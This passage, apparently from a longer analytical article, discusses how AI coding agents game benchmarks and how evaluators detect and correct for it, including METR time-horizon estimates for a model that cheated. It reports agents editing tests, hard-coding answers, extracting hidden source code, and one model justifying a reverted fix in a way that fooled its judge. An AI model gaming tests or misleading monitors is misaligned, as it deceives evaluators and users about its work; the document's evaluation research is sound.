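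These rates do not tell us how many passes on an ordinary benchmark are gamed. On an impossible task, cheating is the only way to pass, whereas on an ordinary one the agent may simply solve the problem. Suppose an agent honestly solves a share *h* of the tasks and games a share *c* of the rest. Then:

- Gamed share of passes = *c*(1 − *h*) / [*h* + *c*(1 − *h*)]

If *c* is 54%, about 12% of the passes are gamed when the agent can solve 80% of the tasks, but only 3% when it can solve 95%. These figures assume that the agent games tasks it cannot solve as often as tasks that nobody can solve, and there is little reason to expect that. The agent could edit the tests in the experiment, but the standard SWE-bench procedure hides them. An agent may also fail an ordinary task without realising it, and then it has no particular reason to cheat.

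Some of the violations are also less troubling than the word "cheating" suggests. Gabor and colleagues point out that many involved correcting a test that was wrong. The instructions forbade this, but some users would want it.

### Gaming when an honest solution exists

Gabor and colleagues gave agents 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems, with access to most of the test cases and the script that ran them. Nine of the problems were ambiguous, meaning their tests rejected some valid answers or contained errors. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5, gamed four of those nine but only one of the other 145 (0.7%). On METR's longer and more complex tasks, GPT-5 gamed the task in 18 of 789 runs (2.3%). CAISI reported a rate of 0.2% across five models on SWE-bench Verified.

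Gaming rates measured on easy tasks may be too low for hard ones. Thaman made harder versions of the tasks by adding data, tightening time limits and including misleading material, while leaving the opportunities for shortcuts unchanged. This raised the median number of tool calls in an honest solution from 12 to 23. The gaming rate rose for all 13 models, for example from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3 and from zero to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet's small increase could be chance, but chance is unlikely to explain increases in all 13 models. Evaluators who want to know what a frontier model can do need hard tasks, where gaming seems to be most common.

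### Trying to pass without solving the task

An evaluator can start auditing the grader before any model takes the test. They first submit an empty submission and a plainly wrong one, and check whether either passes. Then a person or an AI agent looks for less obvious ways to pass without doing the task.

Wang and colleagues automated this search in a system called BenchJack. An AI agent maps how a benchmark runs and scores its tasks, looks for eight classes of flaw, and then builds a working demonstration that scores as high as it can without solving any tasks. The classes include poor separation between the agent being tested and the grader, answers the tested agent can access, and graders that rely on output it can influence. In May 2026, the researchers reported that BenchJack had found 219 flaws in ten popular agent benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, and had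 reached near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving a task.

The published scores on those benchmarks may still be accurate, since BenchJack was searching for loopholes and could read the grading code, while a model taking the test may never look for them. But the result removes a common reason for trusting a high score, which is that only a system with the ability could get one. In the model of slips and guesses, the guess probability *g* could be close to 1 for a system that finds the loophole. The evaluator then needs evidence about what the system did in its runs.

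Most of the flaws affected either a single task or every task in the benchmark. The number of flaws is therefore a poor measure of the danger, because one flaw in the shared grading software can matter more than a hundred flaws in separate tasks.

### Adding held-out tests

New tests of the same behaviour should expose an agent that has fitted its code to the tests it could see. Gabor and colleagues held back 30% of each problem's test cases, up to ten. Across three coding agents, 14 solutions passed all the visible tests but failed a held-out one. On review, seven were reward hacks, three were rough methods that worked only in some cases, and four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case.

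A failure on held-out tests is therefore a reason to look at the run, not proof of gaming. The distinction may not matter for the score, since a program that fails a fair test hasn't solved the problem, whatever its author intended. Passing doesn't prove honesty either. Three of Claude Code's rough solutions also passed the held-out tests, because the benchmark's cases didn't cover the situations where those solutions would fail.

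### Reading transcripts and checking them by hand

An automatic alarm for changes to test files is easy to run but crude. Google's Gemini CLI several times deleted the test script after its correct solution had passed, apparently to tidy up. The alarm would flag those runs, but it would miss an agent that hard-coded the expected answers without touching the test files.

Language models that read the agent's work can cover more kinds of gaming. As a judge on the unambiguous problems in *EvilGenie*, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and had no known misses, but those programs were short. *ImpossibleBench* tested judges on passes known to be violations. The judges caught 86% to 89% of these on the contest problems but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench, where changes span many files. In one miss, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a correct fix to Django's database settings, then reversed it to satisfy the false test.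 It said the change preserved compatibility with older code, and the judge accepted that explanation.

People need to check some of the runs that the judge flagged and some that it did not. In *EvilGenie*, reviewers concentrated on the runs that at least one detector had flagged, so gaming that got past every detector would probably have gone unnoticed. Thaman had 50 flagged and 50 unflagged runs checked by hand. Three of the flagged runs were false alarms, and none of the unflagged runs contained a shortcut.

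Finding no misses in 50 unflagged runs is compatible, at the 95% level, with misses in up to about 6% of all unflagged runs. The classifier flagged only 6.5% of runs under ordinary conditions, so the true rate of gaming could be nearly double the measured one. When gaming is rare, a small sample of unflagged runs is weak evidence of how much the detector misses.

### Repairing the task and running it again

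Fixing one loophole can leave others open. After one round of patching, almost all of BenchJack's original attacks failed, but it found new ones when it searched again. The share of vulnerable tasks fell by more than half on only four of the ten benchmarks. Three rounds of attack and repair reduced that share to below 10% on four better-designed benchmarks, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld, which test agents on websites and desktop computers. A better attacker might still find vulnerabilities in those two that BenchJack missed.

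The benchmarks that resisted repair had a deeper problem, such as running the agent and the grader in the same environment. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) proposes SplitBench, a design that can stop a system from forging a result by running the submitted code in one place and judging its output in another. The expected answers never enter the environment that the agent's code could control. The researchers converted 180 of 202 tasks from two existing benchmarks, and the new graders agreed with the old ones on 98.7% of ordinary attempts. They then had agents attack the converted tasks with full knowledge of the grading code. SplitBench rejected 75% of the completed attacks. Most of the rest got through because the original tests were too weak to catch wrong answers, which separating the agent from the grader doesn't fix.

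New tests can also be wrong. Rajan used a language model to write extra tests for 11 tasks that had accepted wrong fixes or scored poorly in other ways. Of the 105 new tests that gave a clear result, 65 rejected the correct fix. A language model judge had approved many such tests after reading but not running them. Once Rajan ran each test against the correct fix and allowed retries, the process repaired nine of the 11 tasks, by its own measure. Even a test that passes this check may reject a different correct fix, as the Pylint test did.

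After the repair, the evaluator runs the models again and compares the results. When Thaman tightened access to files, checked intermediate steps and protected the grading software, shortcuts fell from 6.5% of runs to 0.8%, while the share of tasks that agents completed correctly hardly changed (83.2% and 82.8%). This suggests the repair removed opportunities for gaming without making the tasks harder to complete honestly. If correct completions had fallen too, the repair might have broken something that honest solutions needed.

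### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Suppose a system has 1,000 passes and 50 of them are gamed. A judge catches 90% of gamed passes and wrongly flags 2% of honest ones:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamed | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Honest | 19 | 931 | 950 |
| Total | 64 | 936 | 1,000 |

The judge flags 64 passes, is right about 45 of them (70%), and misses five it should have flagged. The raw rate of 6.4% is too high because the 19 false alarms outnumber the five misses. There are so many honest passes that even a 2% error rate on them produces this many false alarms. Gabor and colleagues report that METR found a false-alarm rate of 4.6% for a GPT-5 judge on its more complex tasks. At that rate, there would be about 44 false alarms, and only about half the flags would be right.

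For the same reason, the share of correct flags in one study does not carry over to another. Shao and colleagues report that 94% of their judge's flags were right in a hand-checked sample, but 38 of the 50 relevant runs in that sample involved a shortcut. The judge caught 29 of those 38 and wrongly flagged two of the 12 honest runs. If it performed the same way where only 5% of passes involved a shortcut, about one flag in five would be right. This estimate is rough because the rate of wrong flags comes from only 12 honest runs.

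*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies a standard correction from 1978 to judgments by language models. If *f* is the share of passes flagged, *s* the share of gamed passes that the judge catches, and *e* the share of honest passes that it wrongly flags, then:

- True rate = (*f* − *e*) / (*s* − *e*)

In the example, this is (0.064 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02) = 0.05, which matches the true rate of 5%. The correction gives only the overall rate and doesn't identify which 50 passes are gamed, so it isn't enough for rescoring individual runs.

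The estimate's accuracy also depends on the accuracy of the error rates, especially the false-alarm rate *e* when gaming is rare. If the evaluator believed *e* was 4% rather than 2%, the same 64 flags would give an estimate of 2.8%. Distinguishing 2% from 4% takes several hundred honest passes that people have checked.

A more serious failure occurs when the evaluator reuses old error rates for a new model that hides its gaming better. Suppose the new model games 80 of its 1,000 passes and the judge catches only 40% of them. The judge flags 32 gamed passes and about 18 honest ones, or 5% of all passes. Using the old error rates, the evaluator estimates that the new model games 3.5% of its passes. This is lower than the old model's 5%, although the new model's true rate is 8%.

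Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such a reversal in real data, though the task was judging whether answers were correct rather than detecting gaming. Fiedler compared two models on mathematics and biology questions. In biology, one judge's *s* − *e* was 0.18 on one model's answers and 0.53 on the other's, where 1 would be perfect. Applying the same error rates to both models produced a confident estimate that the better model was worse. The correction divides by *s* − *e*, so mistakes in the error rates have a larger effect when the judge is poor.

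The remedy is to measure the judge's errors again for each model by having people check some of the passes it did not flag. For the old model in the example, five of the 936 unflagged passes are gamed, so a reviewer who read 100 would probably find one or none. For the new model, 48 of about 950 are gamed, so the reviewer would find about five. A sample of 100 is too small to measure the judge's catch rate accurately, but it would very likely show that something had changed, if the reviewer can recognise gaming that the judge missed.

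## Deciding how to count runs in which the model cheated

After the review, an evaluator must decide whether to count the runs in which the model cheated as failures, count them as successes or exclude them. When cheating is rare, the choice hardly matters. The o3 model's two lookups on SWE-bench Verified, for example, made a difference of only 0.4 percentage points. But in June 2026, the choice changed METR's estimate of one model's ability by a factor of more than 20.

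That estimate was a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that a system is estimated to complete with a stated probability, usually 50%. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* to make benchmark results meaningful in human terms. The best models then had a 50% time horizon of around 50 minutes.

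### From human times to a time horizon

METR first finds out how long each task takes a person. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI system (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average does. For example, times of one hour and four hours have a geometric mean of two hours and an ordinary average of two and a half. METR had no usable human times for 29% of the 228 tasks and relied on an expert's figure instead, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a statistical reanalysis of METR's data.

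The AI system then attempts each task several times, and each attempt is either a pass or a failure. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, an S-shaped curve that falls from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones. METR (2026) gives the formula in a March note on its modelling assumptions. It can be written as:

- P(success) = 1 / [1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*]

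Here *t* is the time a human takes to do the task, *h* is the system's 50% time horizon, and *β* is the slope, which sets how fast the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *t*/*h* is 1 and the probability is one half for any slope. The 80% time horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*).

Suppose a system has a horizon of four hours and a slope of 0.6, close to what METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 imply. The curve predicts that it will pass 70% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 30% of 16-hour tasks. Its 80% time horizon is only 24 minutes. Under the formula, each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by the same proportion, here about a third.

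METR chooses the *h* and *β* that make the observed passes and failures most probable. It groups similar tasks into families and divides each task's weight by the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated ones. To get a confidence interval, METR repeatedly draws random samples of the families, tasks and attempts, then refits the curve to each sample.

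A four-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the system can work alone. AI systems usually finish these tasks several times faster. The system's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, rather than being 50% on every four-hour task. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 passed about a third every time, failed about a third every time and had mixed results on the rest.

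### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI gave METR access to its GPT-5.6 Sol model before releasing it. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic scaffold. In some runs, Sol put exploits into its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. On another task, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

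| How METR counted cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | None given |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |

METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement of Sol's capabilities. No task in the suite takes a person more than 30 hours, and METR treats all estimates above 16 hours as unreliable. The 270-hour figure therefore refers to tasks about nine times as long as the longest in the suite. The upper end of the last interval, 11,400 hours, is nearly six years of full-time work.

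How Sol compares with other models also depends on how cheated runs are counted. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that 11.3 hours puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. If the cheated runs counted as successes, Sol would be far ahead of both.

The first two estimates differ by a factor of about 24, but Sol need not have cheated in most of the runs it passed, because the time horizon magnifies differences in pass rate on the longest tasks. With the slope held at 0.6, a system that passes 45% of 16-hour tasks has a horizon of about 11 hours, and one that passes 85% has a horizon of about 290 hours. That difference of 40 percentage points is enough to produce a gap as large as Sol's. METR fits a new slope to each set of results, so this calculation is only a rough guide to the size of the effect.

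### What each rule assumes

The three rules are easier to compare on a plain pass rate. In a hypothetical test, a system attempts 20 tasks once each. It passes six and fails eight without cheating, and passes the other six by cheating.

| Rule | Pass rate | Question it answers | What it assumes about honest ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count cheating as failure | 6/20 = 30% | How often does the system do the task within the rules? | It could not have solved any of the six honestly |
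| Count cheating as success | 12/20 = 60% | How often does the system satisfy the grader by any means? | It could have solved all six honestly |
| Drop the cheated runs | 6/14 = 43% | How often does the system pass when it doesn't cheat? | It would have solved the six at the same rate as the other 14 |

All three figures are correct answers to the questions in the third column. The assumptions in the last column come in when someone reads a figure as an estimate of how many tasks the system could have solved with no shortcut available. Let *H* be the number of honest passes, *C* the number of cheated runs, *N* the total number of runs and *q* the share of the cheated runs that the system would otherwise have passed honestly. Then:

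- Honest pass rate = (*H* + *qC*) / *N*

Counting cheating as failure sets *q* to 0, and counting it as success sets *q* to 1. Dropping the runs in which the model cheated sets *q* to the pass rate in the other runs, which is 6/14 here. This estimate is unbiased only if cheating is unrelated to whether the model could have solved the task without cheating.

There are good reasons to expect a relation, but its direction may vary. Thaman found that all 13 models gamed more often when tasks were made harder. If a system cheats mainly when it is stuck, *q* is low and dropping the runs overstates its ability. Lookups can have the opposite effect. Cursor's results suggested that Claude Opus 4.8 could have solved about three-quarters of the tasks where it looked up the developers' fix. If *q* were 0.75 in the invented test, the honest pass rate would be 52.5%, and dropping the runs would understate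 it by almost ten points.

Dropping runs can also remove whole tasks. Repeated attempts at the same task tend to have the same result. Nguyen and Fithian found that a system's attempts at a task all passed or all failed 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent. If cheating clusters in the same way, a system that cheats once on a task will often cheat on every attempt, leaving no honest attempts to count. METR reports that dropping Sol's cheated runs left no data for several informative long tasks. These tasks most strongly determine where the curve crosses 50%, and without them the interval became almost useless.

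### Bounds and reruns

Without further evidence about the six cheated runs, an evaluator can conclude only that the honest pass rate on these 20 tasks is between 30% and 60%. That range is enough for some decisions. A firm that needs a pass rate of at least 25% can use the system, and one that needs 70% can reject it, without knowing whether the system would have passed those six tasks honestly. A firm needs more evidence only if its threshold falls between the two bounds.

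The next step is to close the loophole and rerun the six tasks. If the system now passes two honestly, fails three and finds a new way to cheat on the last one, there are now eight honest passes in total and one unresolved run. The honest pass rate is then between 40% and 45%, a range of five points instead of 30.

Rerunning only the cheated tasks can overstate the model's ability, however, because the model may get a second chance at tasks where it was stuck. Suppose a model solves a task honestly in half of its attempts and cheats whenever it gets stuck. Half of the original runs are honest passes. If the evaluator reruns the other half with the loophole closed, the model will pass half of those, and the combined pass rate will be 75% rather than 50%. Rerunning all 20 tasks with the loophole closed avoids this problem but requires more runs.

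The bounds also depend on the detector. If one of the six honest passes was an undetected cheat, the original lower bound falls to 25%. Sampling error adds uncertainty that the bounds don't include. Even if the evaluator knew the system had solved exactly eight of the 20 tasks honestly, the 95% confidence interval for its pass rate on similar tasks would run from about 19% to 64%.

Sol's 11.3 and 270 hours are not strict bounds, because changing a failure to a success can lower a time horizon, although it always raises a pass rate. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, sometimes failed very easy tasks. When METR changed all of the model's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, because the fitted curve no longer had to stay shallow to accommodate those failures. Counting Sol's cheated runs as successes only on short tasks might therefore produce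 an estimate below 11.3 hours. To get strict bounds, an evaluator would have to try many combinations of successes and failures for the cheated runs.

### METR's standard rule

METR counts cheated runs as failures. It defines cheating as improving a result by exploiting bugs or using forbidden strategies "rather than solving the task within the expected evaluation constraints". By that definition, a cheated run isn't a completed task, so it would be odd to score it as one. Counting these runs as failures also keeps every task in the data, which matters when only a few tasks are long enough to be informative. Language models, keyword searches and staff flag suspicious runs, and several people review them before METR changes any scores.

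The rule suits someone who wants to use the system for work. A client who asked for a working program and received one that passes the tests but doesn't work would call the job a failure, even if the system could have done it properly. For this purpose, 11.3 hours is the most relevant of the three estimates, although its interval is wide.

Scoring cheated runs as failures is less suitable for an inability claim, such as the claim that a model is not capable enough to be dangerous. It treats tasks that the model might have solved without cheating as tasks that it could not solve, so a model that cheats more appears less capable and therefore safer. For these claims, the evaluator should start from the upper bound, which counts cheated runs as successes, and lower it only with evidence, such as reruns. Some cheating may also be evidence of a dangerous skill. For example, extracting hidden source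 code from a test environment is relevant to a claim about hacking, even though it does not prove that the model can build software.

METR concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models in software and research, and that it would not enable fully automated AI research. It based these conclusions on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores, not on the 11.3-hour estimate. That is reasonable when a measurement fails, but it supports a weaker conclusion than a sound measurement would. The other scores came from OpenAI, Sol's developer, whose communications and legal staff also had to approve METR's post, and a trend can't show whether a particular model has departed from it.

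The standard rule also makes the estimate sensitive to the instructions. METR believes that prompts and the exact wording of tasks can affect how often models cheat, as Zhong and colleagues found with their impossible tasks. A stricter prompt could raise Sol's time horizon without any change to the model, if Sol then solved some of the tasks honestly. Publishing the result under all three rules, as METR did, shows readers how much the estimate depends on the choice of rule. Also publishing the number of cheated runs on each task would let readers calculate their own bounds.

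### Whether human time measures difficulty

An estimate of 11.3 hours would be imprecise even for a model that never cheated. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, attributes this to a nearly saturated benchmark with few very long tasks, and to human completion times that were guessed rather than measured for many of those tasks. Sol's interval under the standard rule, 5 to 40 hours, lies almost entirely within Opus 4.6's, so the two estimates don't justify ranking either model above the other.

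When tasks are scarce, a few results can have a large effect. *How to game the METR plot* (2025), by the pseudonymous blogger shash42, points out that METR's original suite had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range in which the best models of 2025 fell. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed about 60% of the tasks that took one to two hours, but its time horizon was 59 minutes because it failed all six tasks that took two to four hours. The suite has since grown, but the problem now affects longer tasks. When METR left out the tasks whose details are public, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from about 12 hours to just over seven. Five machine learning research tasks accounted for nearly all of that drop. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on the public tasks.

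The time a task takes humans may also be a poor guide to how hard it is for AI systems. METR fits its curve on the assumption that every doubling of task length adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems by using a flexible curve, shared by all systems, in which difficulty could rise faster at some lengths than at others. Their fuller version also gives each task its own difficulty, estimated from which systems passed it. Task length predicts the average difficulty, but individual tasks and families of tasks can be easier or harder than average for their length.

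They found that over most of the range, difficulty rises fairly steadily with the time a person needs, but it barely changes between two and 30 minutes. A task that takes a person 25 minutes is on average only slightly harder for an AI system than one that takes three minutes. A rise in time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller advance than a rise from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same size on METR's chart.

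Nguyen and Fithian also tested how well the curves predicted results on task families they had left out of the fitting. Both of their versions did better than a METR-type curve on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement came from systems with horizons of two to 15 minutes, such as those of the GPT-4 era. The old and new curves nearly coincide for the strongest systems, so the flat stretch barely changes estimates like Sol's 11.3 hours.

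Their result is a better argument against the 270-hour figure. If the relation between human time and difficulty changes within the range METR has tested, there is no particular reason to expect it to stay the same beyond 30 hours. Tasks that take a person 100 hours might be barely harder for an AI system than 30-hour tasks, or much harder.

Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each system's ability directly from its results, without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these estimates matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own time horizons did. METR's chart may therefore show accurately which systems are more able, even where the hours on its vertical axis shouldn't be taken literally. The reanalysis assumes, however, that the tasks represent the work people care about. It also takes the recorded passes and failures as given,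 and fitting a better curve can't correct a score that was wrong because the system cheated.

### Levels and trends

METR puts more weight on the trend than on any one estimate. In a January note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) describes the rate of improvement, a doubling every six to seven months over the long run, as among the most important numbers to estimate. The note's author, who helped write the original paper, had no idea whether Claude Opus 4.5's true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

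A later reanalysis supports this view. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) examined how errors in the human times affect the results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would move the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

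An error that multiplies all the human times by the same factor also multiplies every system's horizon by that factor, so on a logarithmic chart the whole line moves up or down and its slope stays the same. The slope would change only if the error differed between short and long tasks. ErnestScribbler could not rule out one such error, which would occur if METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people.

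Evaluators face a similar decision about failed human attempts when they estimate how long a task takes. METR leaves these attempts out of its estimates because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. But some people probably failed because the task would have taken them too long, and leaving out their attempts makes the task look shorter than it is. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed attempts raised the time horizons by 28% to 47%. Excluding failed attempts or cheated runs is harmless only if the failures or cheating are unrelated to what the evaluator is trying to measure.

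A stable doubling time does not make forecasts reliable either. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) fitted four growth curves to the same data. The curves matched past results about equally well but gave very different forecasts.

None of these checks protects the trend from cheating, because cheating doesn't shift all systems by the same factor. It doesn't affect the horizon of a model that never cheats, but it can greatly change the horizon of a model like Sol. The gap between 11.3 and 270 hours is about 4.6 doublings, or a year and a half of progress at the recent rate that Moss derives from METR's data, one doubling every four months. If newer models cheat more than older ones, METR's standard rule will understate the growth in what models can do, and counting cheated runs as successes will overstate it. Applying one rule to every model doesn't remove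 the distortion, so a chart of the trend should plot a model that cheats often as a range, not a single point.

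## Finding what the test leaves out or fails to draw out

A system can pass every task without taking shortcuts and still lack much of the ability that people infer from its score, because the tasks cover only part of that ability. Messick called this construct underrepresentation. A system may also have an ability that its score doesn't reflect, because the evaluator ran it badly or because the system held back. Both problems affect the claim that an AI system can do AI research, which METR spent much of 2026 trying to assess.

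### Mapping the tasks to the ability

An evaluator can look for gaps in four steps:

1. List the parts of the ability, working from the job itself rather than from the test.
2. For each task, note which parts a system needs in order to pass, and which parts the evaluator has already done for it.
3. Mark the parts that no task requires, or that only a few tasks or easy versions of tasks require.
4. Write tasks to fill the gaps, or narrow the claim until it fits the tasks.

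Evaluators are most likely to go wrong on step 2, because a task's description can make it sound more demanding than it is. "Find out why this model trains slowly" sounds like research, but if the evaluator has supplied the code, the measure of success and a short list of possible causes, the system only has to test each cause in turn.

The research group Epoch AI divides AI research into six kinds of activity, and OpenAI uses these categories to sort the work its researchers hand over to agents, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI首度公布“内部RSI进展”* (龙, 2026). The table compares these categories with some of METR's tasks. When METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 in September, it used Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a restricted version of a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and LMCA, a set of conceptual arguments that people have rated. For Claude Mythos 5.1,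 METR (2026) added Sunlight, in which an agent does open-ended research and writes a report. Since November, METR has also had models design new evaluations. The last column is a judgement about what these tasks probably miss.

| Part of AI research | METR tasks that require it | Probable gap |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding what to do | None directly | Choosing a question, and dropping one that isn't working |
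| Designing the study | Evaluation design | Whether the design holds up when someone carries it out |
| Building code and data sets | Most software tasks; the speedrun | Large private projects that many people share |
| Running training and evaluations | The speedrun | Runs that take weeks and cost too much to repeat |
| Analysing experiments and models | Sunlight; LMCA in part | Deciding which of several conflicting results to trust |
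| Communicating findings and decisions | Sunlight | Convincing colleagues who have reason to doubt the result |

The speedrun covers implementation and optimisation well, but it doesn't test research without quick feedback. The system changes some code, trains the model and gets a time, which soon shows whether the change helped. Researchers often have to work without that, because a method that helps a small model may fail on a large one, and nobody finds out until someone pays to train the large model.

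The gaps matter because a system can be good at the tested parts without being good at the others. In its June report on Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) found that the model solved some software tasks that no public model had solved before, but on a more open-ended research task it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise.

An average can make such a weakness look small. Suppose a system does four of the six parts well 90% of the time and the other two only 30% of the time. Its average is 70%, but if a project needs all six to go right and the errors are independent, the system completes only about 6% of projects. If we tested only the four strong parts, we would estimate 66%. The completion rate would be higher in real projects, where researchers can go back and correct a bad choice, but a test that leaves out the weakest parts will still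 overstate what the system can finish.

The parts can be too broad. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, in OpenAI's internal data, agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs a finished model. Both kinds of task would fall under the well-covered half of the table.

It also helps to check whether two properties of the tasks always occur together. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's failures on METR's two-to-four-hour tasks could reflect the tasks' length or their subject, since most of the six tasks came from hacking contests. *How to game the METR plot* points this out and suggests that Anthropic may have been cautious about hacking because it is a dangerous skill. Six tasks are too few to separate the effect of length from that of subject, which can be large. METR found time horizons 40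 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software and research tasks, partly because the models see poorly.

Narrowing the claim is often the quickest remedy. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an "automated research intern", defined as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at OpenAI still set priorities and judge which results to pursue. Tests cover those parts of research worst, and because the claim leaves them out, it needs much less evidence than a claim that the system "can do AI research".

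In OpenAI's data, planning also makes up only a small share of the text its agents produce. This is weak evidence that agents plan badly, because a decision to abandon a project may take one sentence, while the project's code takes thousands of lines.

### METR's November 2026 update

METR's own suite had few long tasks. METR (2026) noted in its progress report for February that most of the tasks behind its original time horizons took people eight hours or less. A January revision raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, out of 228 (METR, 2026), which was still few for models that could do a day's work.

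On 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's results on a harder suite, which includes much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the best recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task they can finish has been doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the length grows tenfold in a year. At METR's earlier figure for recent models, a doubling every four months, it would grow eightfold.

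Most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, because paying experts to spend a week on each task is expensive. As with the older suite, errors distort the doubling time only if they differ between short and long tasks. Suppose METR's estimates for the new long tasks are double the true times, and the times for shorter tasks are right. A year that appears to contain 3.3 doublings would then contain 2.3, and the true doubling time would be about five months, which is still very fast. On the older suite, ErnestScribbler found that allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened the confidence intervals by 14%, and the effect is presumably larger when more of the times are estimates.

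The update also includes tasks that call for judgement, and models did worse on these. In one, models designed AI evaluations for METR's researchers, and METR staff scored the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than humans.

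Models are also getting better at designing evaluations. A year earlier their designs were "clearly below the bar", and METR now rates those of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". But staff found none of the designs useful, so the bar is probably lower than the standard a design must meet for METR to use it.

Poor judgement may not be the only reason for the low scores. METR's researchers know which evaluations they already have, which ones failed and what they need next, and a model may not. It could therefore produce a sensible design that is useless to METR, and part of the task's difficulty would then have nothing to do with judgement. METR could check this by giving the same brief to capable researchers from outside the organisation. If their designs were no better, the task would mostly be measuring familiarity with METR. People's ratings are the only answer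 key for the philosophical arguments, so a model that disagrees with the raters loses marks even where it is right. Having so few judgement tasks also makes it hard to tell how fast models are improving at them.

### How automatic grading narrows the test

Evaluators mostly write tasks that a program can check, because a program can grade thousands of attempts overnight and do so consistently, while experts are slow, costly and tend to disagree. As a result, most benchmarks consist of well-defined, self-contained and easily verified tasks, according to Understanding AI. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calls this a selection bias towards cut-and-dried tasks, even within computer science.

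The bias is more serious because models improve faster on some kinds of work than on others. Reinforcement learning, like testing, needs a way to score attempts, so it works best on checkable tasks. Tests therefore contain too much of the work that developers can most easily train models to do, and a rising score can greatly overstate progress on other work. OpenAI's models, for instance, do worse on the jobs its own employees give them than on METR's original tasks.

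Benchmark developers also choose tasks by expected difficulty. METR mostly writes tasks that models can't do yet but might manage in one or two years. This keeps the test informative for a while, but it leaves out tasks that seem too hard for models to manage in that time. Models that later pass nearly everything in the suite can do the tasks developers expected them to manage soon, but may still be unable to do the rest of the job.

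Closing loopholes can make a test narrower still. The easiest fix for a task with a gameable grader is to delete the task, and open-ended tasks tend to have the most gameable graders. Suppose a research test has 40 tasks with exact answers and 10 that need judgement, and a system honestly passes 32 of the 40 and two of the 10, for a score of 68%. If the evaluator drops the 10 because other systems have learned to exploit the grader, the score rises to 80%. The new test is harder to cheat on, but it is a worse measure of research because it no longer includes the tasks that need judgement.

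Less drastic repairs can also narrow what a test covers. SplitBench leaves 22 existing tasks unconverted, and if those tasks tested something different, the protected version no longer tests it. After closing a loophole, an evaluator should check the content map for parts of the ability that have lost coverage. If a part has lost its only tasks, a small set that experts grade by hand may be more useful than another hundred graded automatically.

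### When a test cannot set an upper bound

To show that a model cannot do something, evaluators need an upper bound on its capabilities, and a test provides one only if it includes tasks the model reliably fails. In June 2026, METR tried to get a quick upper bound for Claude Mythos 5 by running it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. METR reported that the model did too well for these tasks to provide one, and that setting an upper bound by testing alone would require more hard tasks.

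The remaining failures also provided little evidence of the model's limits. Mythos 5 sometimes failed difficult tasks because it misread subtle instructions. It might have passed with clearer instructions, so these failures don't show that it couldn't do the work itself.

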